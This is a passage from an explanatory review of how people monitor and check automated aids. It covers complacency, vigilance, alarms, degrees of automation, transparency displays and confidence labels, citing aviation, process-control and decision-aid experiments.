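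This is why the mix of errors matters as well as their number. If an alarm often misses faults, the operator has to keep looking at the gauges even while it is silent. If its errors are mostly false alarms, the operator only has to look when it sounds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. The paper concludes that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. There must be a limit, because each false alarm interrupts the operator's other work, and people may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

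### Complacency or sensible sampling

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not show that anyone was complacent. Even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking at something else when a failure happens. Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds and the best policy, given everything else a pilot has to do, is to look at it every 20 seconds. A pilot who follows that policy will miss half the warnings. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that people look less often.

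The 1993 experiment did not include such a comparison. It counted the failures people detected, and people who rarely look at the automation detect few failures, whether because they are busy or because they trust it too much.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculated how much people lost by departing from it. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than others, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

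In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best monitoring strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the analyst's formula, a program that fails less often needs fewer checks. Someone who checks an aid less as it proves reliable could therefore be complacent under Bagheri and Jamieson's model but sensible under the formula. The choice between them has to be based on the details of the task, such as how long a failure stays visible and how serious it is to miss one.

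Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, agreed that researchers need a standard but replied that later experiments had used one. In the life-support simulation, for example, researchers could count the necessary readings that a student skipped. Others had used eye trackers to test whether people who missed a failure had looked less at the relevant display.

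They also argued that counting looks is not enough, because complacency can affect how much attention people pay while looking. Students who looked without seeing would count as ideal monitors in a model that only measures how often people look. In the analyst's formula, these students have a low *d* rather than a long *T*.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude in their review that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. Moray and Inagaki could accept the first point, since checking the automation takes more attention away from other work when there are competing tasks. The other two are harder to explain as sensible decisions about how often to check, because people trying to find the best interval between checks should get closer to it with practice. They might still not improve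 if the automation fails too rarely for them to learn from it, or if nobody tells them what they missed.

The life-support standard does not fully address Moray and Inagaki's objection either. It covers the readings a student needs to be certain of a diagnosis, but not which readings are worth the effort. A student who skips one reading after the aid has been right many times might be making a reasonable trade-off. The experimenters had told students to check everything, so skipping a reading broke an instruction, but it did not necessarily mean that the student had divided their attention badly. An employer who wants to prevent missed failures needs to know which of these problems occurred.

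If people already check the automation about as often as they should, telling them to be more vigilant will make them neglect their other work. Giving them less to do or making each look quicker would be better. If they look less than their own interests or instructions justify, information about the automation's failures might be enough. An experiment could distinguish these cases by varying how hard it is to look and how serious a missed failure is, then comparing how often people look with how often they should according to a model. Eisma and colleagues describe three experiments, with five people each, in which Michael Fleetwood did something similar with dials. He awarded different numbers of points for catching different events and added a delay before people could see a new dial. Both affected how long people looked, but nothing was automated, so the results don't show whether people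 are complacent about automation.

### Watching is tiring

So far we have treated the effort of each check as fixed, but checking can become harder or less effective over time. Psychologists call the fading attention that Bainbridge described the "vigilance decrement". For a long time, the usual explanation was that watching is so undemanding that people become drowsy. By the late 1990s, another explanation was that repetition makes people "mindless", so they put less effort into the task and respond by routine.

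In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the second explanation on 64 students. Each sat alone in a soundproof chamber for 50 minutes and inspected pictures of electronic parts. A new picture appeared every three seconds and stayed on the screen for a fifth of a second. Each picture showed a large dot between two small ones. One part in 20 was faulty, with a small dot slightly too far from the centre. The students had handed over their watches and phones and did not know how long the session would last.

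Half the students pressed a key for each faulty part. The other half pressed it for each good part and did nothing for a faulty one, so they pressed the key hundreds of times with few interruptions. Supporters of the mindlessness theory had designed this second version to encourage routine responses. If the theory were right, this version should have taken less effort than the first.

Detection fell over the session in both groups, and somewhat more in the group that pressed for faulty parts. Both groups gave almost identical workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, near the upper end of the scale. A separate group of students, who sorted playing cards, gave much lower ratings. Both inspection groups also reported more worry and distress and less engagement than the card sorters. Grier and colleagues concluded that watching takes a lot of effort, even when the task encourages people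 to respond automatically.

The evidence against mindlessness is weaker than the title suggests. Only 16 students in each inspection group filled in the workload questionnaire, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. The card sorters worked for four minutes and the inspectors for 50, so some of the inspectors' extra workload and distress may come from spending nearly an hour alone in a chamber. People can also find it tiring to keep bringing their attention back to a dull task, in which case high effort and frequent lapses would occur together.

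Other evidence, however, suggests that watching is hard work. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews studies in which people rated their workload higher when researchers made the signals harder to process. Distress also increased with difficulty. In other studies, ultrasound showed that blood flow in the brain changed as performance declined, which makes it hard to dismiss the workload ratings as complaints about boredom.

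Researchers still dispute the cause of the decline. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast theories that watchers get bored because they have too little to do with theories that watching uses up particular mental resources faster than people can restore them. Extra work might keep bored watchers alert, but it should make overloaded watchers perform worse, and rest should help them. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed many more failures when they had other tasks, but that does not refute the boredom theories, since those tasks also required them to look away from the gauges.

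In that simulation, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, probably because the task was easier than inspecting parts that appear for a fifth of a second. A pointer at the end of a gauge is easy to see, and failures came every few minutes. Grier's students had to compare each distance with one they remembered, and they could not look again. An office worker who supervises a program may have a task with features of both. The records stay on the screen as long as needed, but the worker has to compare them with the originals to notice an error.

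Tiredness could both lower *d*, the chance that a look finds a fault, and make each look take more effort for the analyst with the copying program. Suppose that after two hours *d* has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and the effort of a look has risen from two minutes to four. The lower *d* favors looking more often and the extra effort favors looking less often, so the two nearly cancel out. The best interval shortens only from 10 minutes to about 8.2, and a manager who counted how often the analyst looked would see almost no change. Yet the lowest possible combined loss from looking and from undetected faults rises from 0.40 to 0.98 for every minute the program runs.

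## Advice in a situation that keeps changing

The analyst with the copying program only has to notice a fault. A pilot, an air traffic controller or a control-room operator also has to respond to it, and the situation keeps changing while they decide. Advice that was right when the aid gave it may be wrong a few minutes later. Checking the advice takes time away from controlling the process, and a late correction may not help.

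Under the rule for a single check, *p*·*d*·(*L* − *R*) > *c*, delay can make a check take more time than it saves. In the earlier two-hour example, a five-minute check of a sales figure saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × (120 − 20) = 8 minutes. Now suppose the figure goes straight into a live ordering system, and each minute before the analyst corrects an error adds 10 minutes of repairs, up to the same two hours. By the end of a five-minute check, *R* has risen from 20 minutes to 70, so the check saves an average of only 0.1 × 0.8 × (120 − 70) = 4 minutes, less than the five it takes. A ten-minute check would save nothing, however many errors it found, because *R* would have reached *L*.

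Correct advice can go out of date while someone checks it. Suppose events that change the right answer happen at random, once every 10 minutes on average. The chance that nothing has changed after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10), which is 95% after half a minute and 61% after five minutes. If someone spends five minutes confirming a correct recommendation, there is therefore a 39% chance that it is out of date by the time they finish.

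The cost of checking, *c*, is also higher, because it includes whatever goes wrong elsewhere while the person is looking something up. In Kuhle's model of the researcher, a higher *c* led people either to trust a source outright or to ignore it. We expect the same of a busy pilot.

### One operator and four aircraft

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people, nine of them cadets or air force officers, each supervise four simulated uninhabited aircraft on 30-minute bombing missions. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to make sure they hit 19 targets within set time windows, steer them around enemy defences and answer questions in a chat window. Events such as a new target or a system failure forced a change of plan seven times in the easier session and 13 times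 in the harder one.

Three people used each of four kinds of support. The simplest was a table of targets and times. The second showed the same information as coloured timelines, one for each aircraft. The third added predictions to the timelines. It highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at the same time, and recommended asking for a later deadline for a particular target. The fourth had plain timelines, but the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it during a countdown of up to 30 seconds.

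In the easier session, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the harder session, operators with the predictive aid scored lowest and those with the self-firing aid scored highest, and the difference was statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues had not expected this, because the predictive aid was supposed to prevent overload.

The researchers think the highlighting led operators to try to fix the whole schedule instead of dealing with what was about to happen. The timelines showed the next 15 minutes, and several problems could be visible at once. Moving one deadline usually affected the later targets on the same route. The aid's own recommendations always removed the bottleneck they were meant for, but sometimes created another. Operators with this aid asked for more delays than anyone else, and often kept asking until the last moment, when they were unlikely to get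 one, while other aircraft waited for orders. Operators with either the plain or the predictive timelines also tended to neglect the map, and often sent aircraft straight through defended areas that were visible on it. Those with the table couldn't easily compare aircraft, so they dealt with the next deadline, and they did better than the researchers had expected.

The researchers divided the time aircraft spent waiting by its cause: the operator was working out and entering a command, was busy with another aircraft, or had not noticed that anything was needed. The predictive aid significantly reduced the first kind of waiting compared with the table or plain timelines. But in the harder session, aircraft spent a lot of time waiting for the other two reasons. A test that measured only how fast operators dealt with each aircraft would have made the aid look good.

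Waits that the operator had not noticed made up 63% of the total in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how many aircraft one person can supervise, however well the aircraft fly themselves. They also found a correlation of −0.89 between these waits and the mission score. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a missed target both lowered the score and automatically added 30 seconds of waiting.

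With only three people in each group, one poor operator could have greatly affected the results. The overall effect of the kind of support on scores was also not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The explanation is more convincing than the scores alone, because the researchers watched people chasing delays and the logs recorded the requests. But it concerns one design, which could flag any number of bottlenecks and did not show how uncertain its predictions were. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to other predictive aids.

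The self-firing aid improved performance without leaving people much spare attention. Operators who used it answered the chat questions about as slowly as those with the table, and the researchers suggest that they were working hard to keep track of what the computer was doing. Operators with this aid or the table also destroyed more targets they had been ordered to spare than the other two groups did. The whole experiment produced only eight such mistakes, too few for a reliable comparison, but they show how a veto can fail. If nobody uses it before the countdown ends, the computer acts on out-of-date orders.

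### Acting on a diagnosis while the process runs

The life-support simulation also kept changing while students checked the aid's diagnosis. A repair took 60 seconds, during which the student had to keep the faulty part of the system stable. If the diagnosis was wrong, the fault remained and the student had to go on controlling the system while looking for the real cause.

Manzey and colleagues found that when an aid gave correct advice, almost all of the students' first repairs were right, compared with 91% for students working without an aid. Oxygen was out of range for an average of 103 seconds with the most automated aid and about 140 seconds with the two simpler ones. Part of that difference is unsurprising, since the most automated aid also stabilised the system itself.

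Over two hours of correct diagnoses, students also gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while continuing to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. This was a reasonable way to save time when a system needed attention. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 36% and 50% of the students in each group followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

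In one earlier experiment with the simulation, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another 75% did. Most of the participants who followed it had skipped some of the essential readings. Making readings quicker to open might help people who skip them more than it would help people who open them but miss what they show.

After the researchers took the aids away, students whose aid had done everything were also slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand than they had been at the start. Those who had carried out the repairs themselves, with the aid only advising them, had improved. All the students were still good at diagnosing faults, so those with the most automated aid seem to have missed practice in controlling the system but not in understanding it.

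Experiencing a failure made students more careful. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it failed again at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the other 44. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings, while the others opened 92.0%, but they did not take significantly longer to check. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, yet they kept checking just as thoroughly.

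People who have seen an aid fail may become more careful only about that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants during training to faults that the alarm missed. These participants later relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

How much time an aid leaves for checking may matter too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) with an aid that carried out its own repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. People with this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than people with a less automated one, and coped better when the automation failed completely. They may have checked more because skipping the check would not have started the repair any sooner. However, the groups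 were under different time pressure, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

### Pilots and controllers

Pilots sometimes have only moments to check advice. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots whose simulated aircraft had picked up ice on either the wing or the tail. One aid identified the kind of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right and fewer when it was wrong. The aid that recommended actions did more harm when it was wrong. Pilots often followed wrong advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

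Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They simulated a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots would be freer to choose their heading, altitude and speed. An aid might be especially useful there, because controllers would find it harder to predict where aircraft were going. Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

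Controllers may still do better with an imperfect aid than without one, because one missed conflict doesn't show how they would do over a whole shift. Suppose a controller detects 80% of conflicts alone, 95% when the aid is right and 50% when it is wrong. The controller will detect more conflicts with the aid than alone if the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the experiment does show that professional experience is not enough to protect people from an aid's mistakes.

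### False alarms and misses

Pilots have to keep checking the traffic themselves when an alerting system often misses conflicts. Frequent false alarms make them slower to respond to alerts, which researchers call the "cry-wolf" effect.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, compared these effects in two experiments. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box, which stood in for flying, while a new aircraft appeared on a small traffic display every 10 seconds. An alert warned them of aircraft predicted to come within three miles. In both experiments, a simple on-or-off alert was wrong about 20 of every 80 aircraft. Half of these errors were false alarms and half were misses in the first experiment, while 16 were false alarms and four were misses in the second. Pilots were more accurate and did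 better on the joystick task with the second alert, even though they followed it less readily and it interrupted them more often.

The delay may partly explain the greater accuracy. As an aircraft approaches, it becomes easier to tell whether it will come too close. A pilot who hesitates because of the cry-wolf effect therefore has better information, as Wickens and Colcombe had predicted. That helps only if there is still time to turn away. An earlier warning leaves more time to act but is more likely to be wrong, because the aid has to predict further ahead.

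The results may also make false alarms seem less harmful than they are. More than half of the aircraft in the experiments were on conflicting paths, so 42 of the second alert's 58 alarms were correct. If only one aircraft in 100 were on a conflicting path, about one in 50 of its alarms would be correct, and pilots might reasonably start to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe note that more than half of the alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems.

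They also tried an alert with a middle level for conflicts that were hard to judge. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with it when the joystick task was easy, but slower when the task was hard. The extra level gave pilots more information about each threat but also more to interpret, which may explain why it slowed them when they were busiest.

### Handing over more of the task

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry out the action. Researchers say it has a higher "degree of automation" if it does more of these tasks, or more of the work within one of them. For example, an aid that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only gives a diagnosis.

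*General Aviation News* (2009) describes a study in which the researcher Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulation with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it were worse at detecting collisions.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's *τ*, is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

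| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average *τ* with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation stopped | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks when the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked but made people worse at taking over when it stopped. Six of the 12 experiments found that workload fell with more automation, two found that it rose and four found no relationship.

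The trade-off looked sharpest in the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions. The average *τ* for performance after the automation stopped was −0.90, which suggests that people stay better prepared if they choose the action themselves. But that average came from only two of the six experiments, the life-support experiment and another by the same three researchers.

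*τ* also shows only the direction of an effect, not its size. An employer deciding how much to automate would need to know the size of the effects and how often the automation fails. Suppose automating one more part of a job saves a plant one minute of lost production per hour, but adds five hours of lost production to each failure. The change is worthwhile if failures are more than 300 hours apart on average, though this calculation is much harder when a failure could kill someone.

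The general pattern also has exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues' predictive aid did more than the plain timelines, yet people performed worse with it even when nothing had failed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in a complex system, because they believe complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They prefer to derive design principles from studies of complex work settings. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, so the results are a better guide to the likely direction of an effect than to its size in a real control room.

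### When an aid is not worth switching on

In 1993 the engineer Alex Kirlik argued that a skilled operator may be right to leave an automated aid switched off, whereas these comparisons mostly assume that people use whatever automation they have. He studied aids that take over a task when the operator chooses, as an autopilot does. Such an aid removes one demand but adds the work of programming it and switching it on and off. Kirlik modelled the best strategy for different tasks and aids, and found that this extra work could outweigh the benefit.

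Suppose steering takes up half of a pilot's attention, and an autopilot takes 30 seconds of full attention to set up and switch off. Each minute of use frees 30 seconds of attention, so the autopilot has to stay on for more than a minute to save any. Steering by hand therefore takes less attention if the pilot gets a new instruction every 45 seconds, but the autopilot saves about four and a half minutes of attention between instructions if they come every 10 minutes.

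On this view, when nobody uses an aid, people may have found that it doesn't save them anything, so a manager should not assume that they distrust it or need more training. Making the aid more accurate wouldn't help much if it still took 30 seconds to set up.

People do not always choose the option with the fewest steps, though. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, operators with the self-firing aid could cancel an attack with a single veto, but they used it for only five of the 13 attacks they correctly cancelled. More often, they removed the target from the plan, which took more steps. The researchers took this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just reacting to the countdown.

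Automation can also create work once it is running. In *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) list monitoring it, managing it and dealing with failures and surprises, but they still expect well-designed automation to keep workload at a suitable level if it targets the main sources of work. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload with partly automated driving, while others found levels similar to those of ordinary driving.

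### Who decides when the aid takes over

Adaptive automation could save pilots the trouble of deciding when to use automation. It estimates how busy a person is from signs such as heart rate and eye movements, and takes over tasks when they have too much to do. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested a version of this on 24 US Army aviators, who each did four simulator sessions with several tasks at once.

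The display showed what the automation was doing and why in only two of the four sessions. The researchers also varied whether the aviator chose to hand over a task or the system took it over without the aviator's approval. Each aviator experienced all four combinations.

The more informative display increased the aviators' workload, although Vogl and colleagues had expected it to do the opposite. It also made the aviators less efficient at doing several tasks at once, and worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. Reading about the automation may have taken time that they needed for the tasks themselves, much as the middle level of warning slowed the student pilots when steering was hard.

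Aviators who could choose when to hand over a task kept a better understanding of the situation when control changed hands. They also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching tasks it was already doing. This may be because someone who decides to hand over a task has just been thinking about it, whereas someone who loses it without warning has to work out what has changed. Making the choice takes some effort, as Kirlik's argument suggests, but here the benefits seem to have outweighed it.

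The best results came from voluntary handovers without the extra information, and the worst came from forced handovers with it. Vogl and colleagues recommend the first combination as the default for demanding Army flying, with explanations available on request or at particular stages of a flight. Because every aviator tried all four combinations, differences between individuals are unlikely to explain the results. But the simulator used standard laboratory tasks, and explanations might be more useful on a real flight, where a misunderstanding could be fatal.

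### Asking a chatbot or looking at a dashboard

Factory managers usually follow production on a dashboard of charts and tables, but they can now also ask a language model about the data. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two tools in a study of 134 people who make decisions in industry. Each person used either a chatbot or a dashboard for three tasks, and each task required them to find and combine more information than the last.

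People reported less workload with the chatbot overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions. Those who rated themselves better at working with data did not reliably benefit more from one tool than the other.

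A likely reason is that a chatbot can quickly find a single fact, but a person who has to compare several facts benefits from seeing them all at once. Figliè and colleagues recommend letting people ask a chatbot questions and then check its answers against charts and other evidence.

The researchers deliberately used data that did not change during the tasks. On a working production line, a chatbot's answer describes conditions when the manager asked, and may be out of date by the time the manager has read it and asked a follow-up question. A dashboard can update while the manager is looking at it. The chatbot's advantage might therefore be smaller on a live production line than in this experiment. The chatbot could alert the manager whenever an earlier answer stopped being true, but the manager would then have more alerts to check.

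## Whether showing the reasons makes checking easier

The Army aviators in Vogl's experiment had a higher workload when the display explained what the automation was doing. Designers usually add explanations to make advice easier to check, and this sometimes works, because an explanation can save people a search. But it is also one more thing to read, and it may persuade people to trust advice they haven't checked.

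In the earlier example, where an uncaught error wastes two hours, a five-minute check of the analyst's sales figure lowered the average loss from 12 minutes to 9. If the aid links each figure to the records behind it, the same check might take one minute, which would lower the average loss to 5 minutes. If the aid instead adds a paragraph about how carefully it works, reading it takes a minute and reveals no errors. If the paragraph convinces the analyst that only 5% of figures are wrong, when 10% actually are, a five-minute check seems to save only 4 minutes, so the analyst stops checking. The average loss is then 13 minutes, including the minute of reading.

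### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how much an aid shows of its goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes. Many experiments use the Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. At Level 1, the aid shows its goals and planned actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind its advice, and Level 3 adds the predicted results of following that advice.

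A Level 1 version of the simvastatin alert would show only that the software looks for dangerous combinations of medicines. At Level 2, it would add that clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin and that this patient's record lists both. At Level 3, it would also show the estimated chance of muscle damage if the patient takes them together.

The levels describe how much an aid reveals, not how easily anyone can check it. The Level 2 information includes the patient's use of simvastatin, and the doctor can quickly find out whether the patient still takes it. The Level 3 estimate might be useful, but the doctor has no practical way to test it.

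### Choosing between two vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uninhabited land, sea or air vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on how soon a vehicle would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The screen showed each vehicle's scores on these measures and how much each measure counted. Conditions such as rain changed some of the scores, so students also had to find which map symbols lay along a vehicle's path and add or subtract their effects.

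An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. Students had 25 seconds to choose one, and then found out which was right. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and the researchers had warned students that it would make mistakes.

For 100 missions, students had a basic display that showed how the Recommender weighed the three measures, roughly Level 1. For the other 100, they had a detailed display that covered all three levels. It also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure, with bar graphs showing the conditions it had counted, the amounts it had added or subtracted, and the final scores.

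When the Recommender gave wrong advice, it had overlooked a condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. On the detailed display, students could find these mistakes by comparing the graphs with a separate list of conditions and looking for a missing symbol or a wrong number. Rejecting every plan with a mistake would sometimes have been wrong, because the researchers had also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the correct recommendations.

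| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in rejecting wrong advice. Students with the detailed display had more to look at, but they decided faster and reported less workload, probably because the graphs showed results they would otherwise have had to calculate. The aviators' display described tasks that the automation was already handling, so reading it may not have saved them much work.

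These rates imply that students chose the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions with the basic display and 86.5% with the detailed one. In 20 earlier practice missions without the Recommender, they were right about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds each. The basic display seems to have saved time without improving accuracy, while the detailed one seems to have improved accuracy as well as saving time. But students were still learning during the practice missions, so with more experience they might have done better alone.

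The experiment can't show which part of the detailed display helped, because the reasons and the expected outcomes always appeared together. It also can't show whether students decided faster because checking was easier or because they checked less.

### Catching mistakes or just agreeing more

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. Someone who accepts everything has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero. A display that only made people more likely to accept advice would therefore raise the hit rate and lower the correct rejection rate.

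To separate agreement from discernment, researchers use the measure of sensitivity from the example of the airport security officer. Here it describes how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. If *H* is the hit rate, *J* is the correct rejection rate and *z* converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) + *z*(*J*).

With the basic display, students on average accepted 86% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.66. At that same sensitivity, if they had agreed often enough to accept 91% of correct advice, they would have rejected only about 63% of wrong advice. With the detailed display they rejected 73%, so it helped them tell good advice from bad. But they used the improvement to accept more correct advice, and still followed more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

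Earlier experiments with similar tasks had similar results. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared medium and high transparency. The hit rate was 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium, but correct rejections did not differ overall. With high transparency, people rejected less of the wrong advice when the aid was very reliable than when it was less reliable. They may have stopped studying the details once they had seen that the aid was usually right.

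Tatasciore and colleagues describe two other results. In their own 2023 experiment, transparency made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at this, and they rejected less of the wrong advice. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) includes an experiment in which people accepted more of the correct advice and also rejected more of the wrong advice.

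People may catch so few extra mistakes partly because a single mistake can spread through a display. If the Recommender failed to account for the rain, its graph showed the wrong score, and its table might name the wrong vehicle as better on that measure. A student who looked only at the conclusions would see several parts of the screen agree. To catch the mistake, the student had to compare the graph with the list of conditions, which did not depend on the Recommender's calculation.

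More agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because when three-quarters of the advice is right, a person who is unsure should lean towards accepting it. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with a *d*′ of 1.66 would get the most missions right by accepting 93% of correct advice and rejecting only 57% of wrong advice. They would be right on about 84% of missions, slightly more than the students managed with the basic display. So if every mistake is equally bad, the students agreed too little. An employer who fears one disastrous mission more than several inefficient ones would want them to reject more advice, even if some of it was right.

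*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, tested whether people study an aid's information more carefully when it doesn't tell them what to choose. The researchers separately varied the amount of information and whether the aid made a recommendation. People were better at judging whether the information was accurate when they had no recommendation. But extra information significantly improved their choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. People also chose faster and more accurately with recommendations.

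Letting people decide how much to see doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose the level of transparency used the aid no more accurately than people with a fixed level.

### Labels that show confidence

A person can't check everything carefully, so it might help to know which advice is most likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident. The labels were accurate, since in each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right.

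Students used the labels, rejecting 74% of the Recommender's wrong advice when it was only somewhat confident, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But on the missions where it was only somewhat confident, they also accepted less of its correct advice (87% compared with 91%), took longer and reported more workload. Overall, students with labels were no more accurate or faster than students without them, and reported about the same workload.

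A confidence label gives a person a better estimate of *p*, the chance that the advice is wrong, but it does not make a check quicker or more likely to find a mistake. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the labels to work well alongside the detailed display, because low confidence would prompt students to study the graphs, but they found no sign of this. Students became more suspicious of low-confidence advice but did not get better at judging it.

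The labels could not have improved accuracy much. If students had accepted all the highly confident advice and solved the other missions alone, with the 83% accuracy they had in practice, they would have been right on 86.5% of missions. Students with labels were right on about 85%. The larger benefit would have been skipping the check on half of the missions, but students still spent about 10 to 12 seconds on missions with highly confident advice, so they got little of that benefit.

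Labels can help more when they better separate good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice about icing if they saw the aid's current confidence instead of its overall reliability. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Some pilots rejected all the low-confidence advice, which worked well there but would have been a mistake with the Recommender, whose low-confidence advice was right more often than not.

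Labels may also be more useful to busy people. The students had no other task, whereas graded alarms have improved performance in experiments where people had something else to do. But a label can't reflect a problem that the aid has no information about, and a mistake labelled with high confidence is harder to catch. Students followed more than a third of the wrong recommendations that came with high confidence.

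### Explanations that let people verify the answer

The Recommender followed rules that students could apply themselves. Machine-learning systems often have no such rules to show, so designers explain their output in other ways. The most common method estimates how much each piece of input influenced the answer. For instance, a system that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words that most affected its answer.

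In most experiments, explanations of an AI's advice haven't helped people decide better. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only if they let a person verify the answer. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. The paper lists 29 tasks from earlier research. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

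The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are among the five, because following a highlighted route is much easier than finding one. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a very long time, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

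The same kind of explanation can make an answer easy to check in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer immediately. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader would still have to read the whole review, because it might end by calling the film terrible.

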